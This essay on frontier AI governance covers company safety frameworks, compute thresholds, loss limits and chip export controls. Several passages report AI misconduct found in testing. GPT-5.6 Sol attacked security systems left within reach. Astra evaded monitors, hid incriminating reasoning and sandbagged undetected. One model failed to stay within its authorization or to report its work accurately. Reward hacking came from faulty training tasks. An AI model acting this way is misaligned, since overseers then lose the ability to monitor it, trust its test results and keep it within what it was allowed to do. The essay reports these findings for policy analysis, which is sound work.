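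Other companies have so far borrowed mostly practices that are easy to adopt, such as a type of report or a way of classifying risks. A long delay to a major training run is a much bigger sacrifice, and a rival that doesn't copy it gains ground. Amodei admits a related tension, which is that a company does the most to raise others' standards when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes.

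### Where Cato and Amodei disagree

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued for self-regulation in its October 2026 analysis of the White House accord. It says that rules imposed in advance tend to be too prescriptive and to harm innovation. The accord avoids this by letting each company design its own controls and then prove to an auditor that they are sound. The auditor may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong anyway, the audit record can help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident or a gap in the best practices of the time.

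Cato sees an advantage in letting companies choose their auditors and not requiring the auditors to have a government license. Amodei's proposal is much closer to licensing. Either a government agency would do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government would do it. The tests would be mandatory for every model above a compute threshold and would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

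Cato and Amodei also disagree about timing. Cato still thinks the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. Amodei thinks that was true until recently, but that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model mean disclosure is no longer enough. In his November essay, he goes further and proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

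Amodei does share Cato's wish for limits on the government. He would let the government block a release only because of his four risks, and he would add protections against political favoritism.

Amodei's argument about timing is more convincing, at least for cyberattacks. The case for waiting depends on how little people understand a risk, so it weakens as they learn to measure it, and testers can now measure quite precisely what a model can break into. The case for waiting remains stronger for recursive self-improvement, because there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to it.

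### How a company safety framework works

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Most later frameworks have the same basic structure. OpenAI's is a good example because the company publicly applied every step of it to Astra in the summer of 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 15, 2025, appears to be the latest, and the company was still using its thresholds in November 2026.

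The process starts with naming a dangerous capability. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law defines catastrophic risk at a much lower level of harm. Three capabilities currently meet OpenAI's criteria, and each has two thresholds.

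| Capability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
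| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Next, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model, and human experts investigate further if the results are high or unclear. The testers use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and they give it the best available tools. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the same model.

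Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well again, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

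An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then compares the results with the thresholds. It uses judgment as well as scores, since a test may be unreliable. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

Each threshold calls for matching safeguards against both malicious users and a model that does harm unprompted. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of such requests in testing, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve still worked. OpenAI also added software that detects misuse, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

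OpenAI tested whether Astra would do harm unprompted by setting very hard tasks and leaving security systems within reach that a model could attack instead of completing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

If the safeguards are missing, the company is supposed to withhold a model below the Critical threshold from release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it launched the model on September 3, only 27 days after the first warning. Later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company explains that the model was not good enough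 at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Astra also exposed a gap in the process. Version 2 contains no standard for Critical safeguards, because OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still promising a revision on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company therefore worked out the safeguards while it was developing the model, paused only the work that did not yet meet them, and decided for itself when they were sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a committee of the company's own board provides the oversight.

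Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes it for depending on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) makes more use of published risk reports and includes rules for choosing outside reviewers.

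Meta first lists outcomes that would be intolerable and the ways someone might use a model to cause them, then tests whether the model would uniquely enable any of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls this approach a promising middle ground between measuring compute and estimating risk directly.

### How the Seoul commitments spread the practice

By May 2024, only three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had a safety framework. That month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep its risk below the thresholds.

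That final promise is stronger than anything in the White House pledges of 2023 and 2026. But each company sets its own threshold, so a company that sets a very high one might never have to stop.

The Paris deadline seems to have prompted companies to act. Meta published its approach on February 3, 2025, and Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework the same month. OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on the promises made at Seoul and at the earlier Bletchley Park summit in Britain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published frameworks, nine of which had adopted theirs after Google DeepMind did. The twelve include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. No national legislature could have regulated all of these companies, and an international treaty would almost certainly have taken longer.

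### What a framework can cover that a FLOP count cannot

A developer can make a model much more dangerous without changing its training compute, by removing a safeguard, publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI's framework requires the company to reassess a model after any significant change of this kind. The company must also assess a distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable, even though distillation may take little compute.

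OpenAI's safeguards also continue after release. When customers let Astra use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, monitoring software checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it partway through a task. OpenAI estimated that similar monitoring inside the company uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A law that counted only training compute would treat two companies with the same training compute alike, even if only one of them did this monitoring.

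Such monitoring has limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its step-by-step reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors. The trend continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found was better still at evading this monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A framework based on testing and monitoring depends on both being reliable, and OpenAI's results suggest that this part of its monitoring is becoming less so.

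A company can also respond to risks that no statute names. In 2025, OpenAI listed "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, as a subject for further research. It planned to assume the worst about a model's abilities if it could not rule out sandbagging. A year later, its testers found that Astra, when pushed to try, could sandbag without being caught. California's law, by contrast, does not require developers to report deception that a test was designed to provoke.

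But naming a risk early doesn't guarantee a strong response. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The only safeguard the framework requires at that level is better security, which mainly helps prevent theft of the model. The framework doesn't limit how much OpenAI can use the model to speed up its own research, a use that supporters of a compute cap want to prevent.

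A legislature could also require monitoring after release or tests for sandbagging, and European officials already ask companies how they monitor models on the market. These examples therefore count against a law that relies only on FLOP, but much less against one that uses FLOP to decide which companies must meet other requirements. The advantage of a voluntary framework is that a company can change it quickly. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework in two years, while California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change the definitions in SB 53.

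### Who gains from strict rules

Strict rules can protect large companies from competition. A safety team, an outside audit and a legal review cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they take up a much bigger share of its budget. The 20% that OpenAI spends on monitoring would scale with a company's size. But OpenAI also expects its staff to decide within 30 minutes whether a serious alert is real, and to pause the activity if they can't tell, which a start-up with 15 employees would struggle to do at night. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the leading laboratories' safety campaign a "moat" for this reason, according to the newsletter AI Central.

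Large companies write voluntary frameworks too, which weakens this argument for them. AI Central makes this criticism of the 2026 accord. The frontier laboratories already had all four layers the accord calls for. If Congress wrote those layers into law, the signatories would comply from the first day, while open-weight developers, mid-sized rivals and independent researchers would have to build them from scratch. Cato, which supports the accord, concedes that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them.

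AI Central also notes that the accord's commitments are weaker than what the signatories had publicly demanded that month. This makes it less likely that they wanted to burden their rivals, since a stricter accord would have done that better. They may instead have wanted a lenient standard to head off a harsher law, which would also be self-interested.

Whether law or self-regulation favors incumbents more depends on whom the rules cover. A legislature can exempt small companies, as California and New York did with their revenue thresholds. It also has to debate a bill in public, where smaller companies can object. A voluntary standard places no burden on outsiders at first, but a court or a customer may later expect everyone to meet it, and by then the large companies will have decided what it requires.

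### Companies that do not sign, and promises without penalties

A voluntary framework binds only the company that adopts it. METR's list of twelve developers includes none from China, and a new laboratory does not have to write a framework.

A company that has not signed can also weaken the promises of those that did. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It reasons that strict safeguards do little good once the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere. To make the change, OpenAI must confirm the facts rigorously, admit the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These clauses are reasonable for a single company, but they let the least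 careful developer influence how careful the others are.

Voluntary frameworks also carry no penalties of their own. OpenAI's employees can report violations, and the company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms them, but OpenAI decides what is appropriate. Outside pressure has to come from customers, employees, the press or a regulator with broader powers, such as the FTC. Whether that pressure is enough depends on how companies have behaved when keeping a promise conflicted with their commercial interests, and some have already rewritten their promises.

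California has partly filled this gap by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but some promises may still be unenforceable. OpenAI (2026) now has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements and a separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond them. If a court treated only the Frontier Governance Framework as the one the law requires, the state could not fine OpenAI under that rule for breaking its more ambitious promises, including the one to halt development at the Critical threshold.

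## Does training compute still show which models are dangerous?

A compute threshold can pick out dangerous models only if they take more compute to train than harmless ones. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Because compute is expensive, developers keep looking for ways to use less of it, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models that lawmakers had in mind. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the Trump White House on AI, shares this criticism and would rather regulate companies than models.

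Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler called training compute a very crude proxy for risk, but they prefer it as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. Defenders and critics therefore disagree mostly about how fast the proxy is getting worse and whether lawmakers can keep correcting for it.

### Algorithmic progress

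Suppose a developer trains a model today with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold in California and New York. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, the time until someone can match the model with no more compute than the threshold is:

years = ln(compute used today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(3)

That gives ln(3) ÷ ln(3) = 1 year for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and ln(30) ÷ ln(3), or about 3.1 years, for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency now improves twice as fast, so that the compute needed falls ninefold a year, the periods shrink to six months and about a year and a half.

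Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), uses very similar numbers for a real model. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the methods that appeared in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, a new model of the same ability would take about 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, because Anthropic has not published a figure for Fable.

The developer of the original model can use the better methods too, and will probably spend another 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a stronger model, which the threshold will cover. But other developers will be able to reach last year's level of ability while staying below the threshold. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks if software companies have spent the year fixing flaws. It is much less tolerable for biological weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen are about as dangerous a year later.

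A steady yearly rate is also a simplification. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a design that activates only part of the network for each token might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. This effect hardly matters between 3 × 10^26 and 10^26 FLOP, but a method developed at the frontier may help a university lab's run, a thousand times smaller, by less.

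### Reinforcement learning and inference

A FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than a FLOP of pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with the leading companies' growing focus on reinforcement learning, which is evidence that this stage of training changed the pace of AI.

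The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, that OpenAI's models showed this speedup in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI helping with research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If the cause was a single switch to a new training method, the link between compute and ability would loosen once, and lawmakers could then adjust the compute threshold. If AI systems are finding better methods themselves, the link will keep loosening, perhaps faster each year.

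The training total does not include inference compute. Customers often decide how much of it to pay for, so regulators cannot count it before a model's release. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to inference-time reasoning. He also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which now looks less likely because OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining results both improved sharply in 2026.

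### Distillation

A company can distill its own models, though people usually discuss distillation as something a rival does. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a likely case in December 2024. Anthropic had announced a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and never released it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished the model and used it to write training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had a good commercial reason to do this. It charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, because large models cost more to run.

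In a case like this, the public sees a small model that took modest compute to train but has the abilities of a much larger one. California counts the compute used to train a model and to modify it later, which does not clearly include the compute used to train its teacher, the larger model it learned from. The AI Act's broader count would probably include the compute used to generate the training data, but that can be small compared with the compute used to train the teacher.

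A threshold based on the leading developer's compute may miss rivals that follow closely, because they can skip the leader's failed experiments and so need less compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream, because distillation is only one way to follow. Followers also copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, train on the same reinforcement learning tasks, and read the same blog posts.

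### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, critics of the 10^26 threshold had to argue from trends and outside estimates. On December 4, 2026, two of Anthropic's cofounders supplied much better evidence. Sam McCandlish wrote that people overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. backslashN notes that he later clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning. That rules out the easiest explanation for the low totals, that Anthropic had left the later stages of training out of its count.

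In an article the same day, Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of new abilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the fullest account. Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one model, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the amount used in a single training run is no longer a good guide to the resulting model's abilities.

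SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models above 10^26 FLOP, so the disclosure means that some of the year's most capable models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. McCandlish said that reliance on this line alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to ITHome. (California's narrow definition of a reportable incident might have excused it anyway.)

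Some readers took too much from the disclosure. "Most" of a year's models includes small, cheap ones, and neither McCandlish nor Kaplan named the frontier-advancing models that stayed under the threshold. Nesov thinks several Opus models did, while the larger Mythos and Fable models probably took more compute. He guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the threshold. If he is right, the threshold still covers each company's largest models but misses some of the ones just behind them. In California, one model over the threshold makes a company a "frontier developer", but the company must report publicly only on its models that cross the threshold.

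Companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so a count of models above either threshold depends on outside estimates. In 2025 these put only a few models above 10^26, but they can be far off. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, and after the disclosure he cut the number of chips in half. If outsiders have also overestimated the compute used for other companies' models, fewer models cross the American threshold than estimated.

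When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the training threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish believes this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two thresholds. He calls the result reasonable. The disclosure is more credible because a company rarely volunteers evidence that a law should cover more of its own products, though it does gain something from advertising its efficiency.

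Lowering the threshold tenfold would not keep it effective for long. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations falls to 10^25 in about two years and one month.

### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki wants developers to measure a model's quality directly. In his November article for OpenAI, he proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit and a concrete milestone they must reach before crossing it, such as a successor to current monitoring, which relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out. They would then set the next limit. Perplexity avoids the main weakness of a FLOP count because it falls when a better algorithm gets more from the same compute. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

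OpenAI tests its models on part of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or average loss, of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These differences in loss look tiny compared with the changes in ability that accompanied them, and Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%, but does not know what they will be.

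Any first limit would have to come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take almost a year and a half at the old rate and about two and a half months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI doing the research.

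It is unclear how much the acceleration in loss means for finished models. METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in its own index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, which three METR researchers published as a hypothesis on December 5. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves. The Swedish article also gives METR's range for the acceleration, from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend.

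Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. His clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. He compares their loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and ITHome reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
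| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but the strongest scored 22 points higher than the weakest. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to about 140.

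Pachocki lists this weakness himself. He could reply that GPT-4.5 had more latent ability than o3 and that OpenAI had not yet drawn it out. Even so, a regulator who used training compute to decide which of the two finished models was more dangerous would have stopped GPT-4.5 instead of o3.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse. It could change how it slows the learning rate at the end of training, give the model an additional training goal besides predicting the next token, or leave its training data in a different format from the test data. None of these changes has to weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would give up almost nothing. Making the model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about its results.

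He also worries that companies would probably respond to such a limit by taking smaller, cheaper base models and training them much harder with reinforcement learning, perhaps slipping some ordinary next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in the reward for even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan links some of the year's alignment incidents to such faulty tasks. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic also warns that companies could use their time under the limit to find better ways to train.

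Anthropic has some evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. It gave four Claude models the same later training and scored them for misaligned behavior in an automated audit, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. This is thin evidence for a general rule because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score.

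OpenAI fears the opposite effect, that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI has seen this as loss falls, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning better than earlier models. He expects companies to strengthen their monitors along with the models. The two scientists mainly disagree about whether monitors can keep up, and neither company's data settles the question.

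A common limit on loss has a more basic problem, which is that different companies' losses aren't directly comparable. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test data, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. The two companies use different data and may also divide text into tokens differently. They could measure loss per byte instead of per token and share a test set, but they would have to keep that test set out of everyone's training data. Pachocki also points out that some unpredictability in the text will always remain, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that minimum, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains in ability from one limit to the next.

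### Capability indexes

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. His list includes a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research and how involved humans remain. Embedded evaluators would check unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for capability research.

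A capability index scores what a model can do, so it captures gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms as well as from pretraining. It also shows how far ahead unreleased models may be. On Anthropic's scale, the company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and an internal model from November scores 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

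A law could not simply replace the 10^26 threshold with a score, though. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares models' general capabilities, and a high score does not show whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. A specialized biological model might help with that and still score very low. Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model, so a regulator would have to prescribe the settings. Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public ones, so the three-point lead of Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra could partly reflect that difference.

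The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law had set its threshold at 155, the developer and the regulator could have cited the same result for opposite conclusions. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer method that gives better-justified ranges and lets people compare two models directly, but no statistical method can make up for tests that are too easy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

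Like any test of a finished model, an index also comes too late to protect the weights during training, and a model could deliberately score badly on it. It works better as a second way to bring a model under the law, alongside a compute threshold, than as a replacement for that threshold.

### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing a company's duties on a trait of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. This avoids the problem of measuring models. Financial regulators already treat large banks this way. Many of the dangers also come from the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and how well it protects its research from thieves.

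Anthropic's disclosure strengthens their case. A company that trained ten models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would use 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total without training a frontier model as California defines it. If Kaplan is right that compute still matters most for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the company's total compute is a better guide to what it can achieve than the compute used in any one run.

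Regulators could measure that total directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for software that detects misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% sits idle. The proposal mainly aims to shift compute away from capability research, but the disclosures would be useful even to a government that wanted no limit, because they would show when a company doubled the compute it used for research, whether in one large run or thousands of small ones.

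The California and New York laws take some account of company size, using a revenue test to reserve the heavier duties for large companies. But the compute test still comes first, so a company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under either law.

A rule based only on the company would also miss a small laboratory that distilled a dangerous model from a stronger one, or fine-tuned an open-weight model, on a budget far below any sensible spending threshold. Spending thresholds, like compute thresholds, become less effective as efficiency improves, though more slowly if large companies keep spending more. Officials who know which companies to watch still have to choose which models to examine, and training compute is a reasonable place to start, along with loss and capability scores.

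### A lower threshold with other ways in

Hooker and Ball were right about the direction. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone no longer identifies the most capable models, and this happened sooner than most defenders of compute thresholds expected. Compute is still useful as a filter. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to cover more Claude models than the current one does. The lower threshold would still exclude the great majority of AI models, which were trained with far less compute, so it is good enough for now for deciding who must file a report and run tests.

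The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it burdens small developers, since many start-ups can now afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's version avoids this by applying only to large developers. But because it doesn't cover small ones, it needs a separate way to reach a dangerous model from an unknown laboratory. One way is the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold, provided that officials hear about the model in time.

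A compute threshold also has to keep falling to cover the same level of ability. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need to drop to about 3 × 10^24 after a year and 10^24 after two. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. California's threshold will probably be out of date more often than the Commission's, because California needs a new law to change it, while the Commission can adjust its threshold itself.

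A compute cap is harder to repair in this way. If a filter misses a dangerous model, officials may still learn of it through a capability test, an embedded evaluator or an incident, but a developer can lawfully build a dangerous model that a cap misses. Supporters of a cap therefore need a much better estimate of how fast efficiency is improving, especially in small runs, than anyone outside the leading companies now has. Davidson wants the companies to publish the measurements of algorithmic progress that they probably already make every few months.

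## Can compute limits be verified and enforced?

To enforce a compute limit, officials need to know how many advanced chips each developer can use and what those chips are doing. They can track the number of chips fairly well, because chips are physical goods that few companies make. To learn what the chips are doing, they need cooperation from the people who run them and a way to check what those people say.

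### Why chips are easier to control than software

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed AI treaties proposed since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a training compute threshold. They explain this by quoting earlier research that describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer. An inspector who knows the number and speed of a company's chips can calculate the most computation they could have done.

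The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have this much computing power. Even fewer can make the hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. China also struggles to make the very fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of these controls.

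Lower limits are harder to enforce. The thresholds that Scholefield and her coauthors list range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. At full rated speed, a single Nvidia H100 performs 10^21 operations in about 12 days but would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25, so inspectors would have to track individual chips to enforce the lowest threshold.

### Export licenses

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales need a license and which to approve. This is the only hardware-level control that governments already use on a large scale, and each administration can decide how strict to make it. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for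 Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If those chips were all about as fast as an H100 and ran at half speed, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under three days. None had shipped by May 11, partly because the Chinese government had told companies to hold off, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

A license covers a sale, so it doesn't show who uses the chip afterward. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule left unclear whether renting out computing time counted. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, and their data centers rented computing time to Chinese companies.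 In one 2025 case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. 80,000 Hours considers renting the largest of China's routes to restricted chips.

BIS moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a license if they know that the data center receiving them will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the rented servers in Malaysia held eight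 chips each, which is typical, the four engineers had about 2,400 chips.

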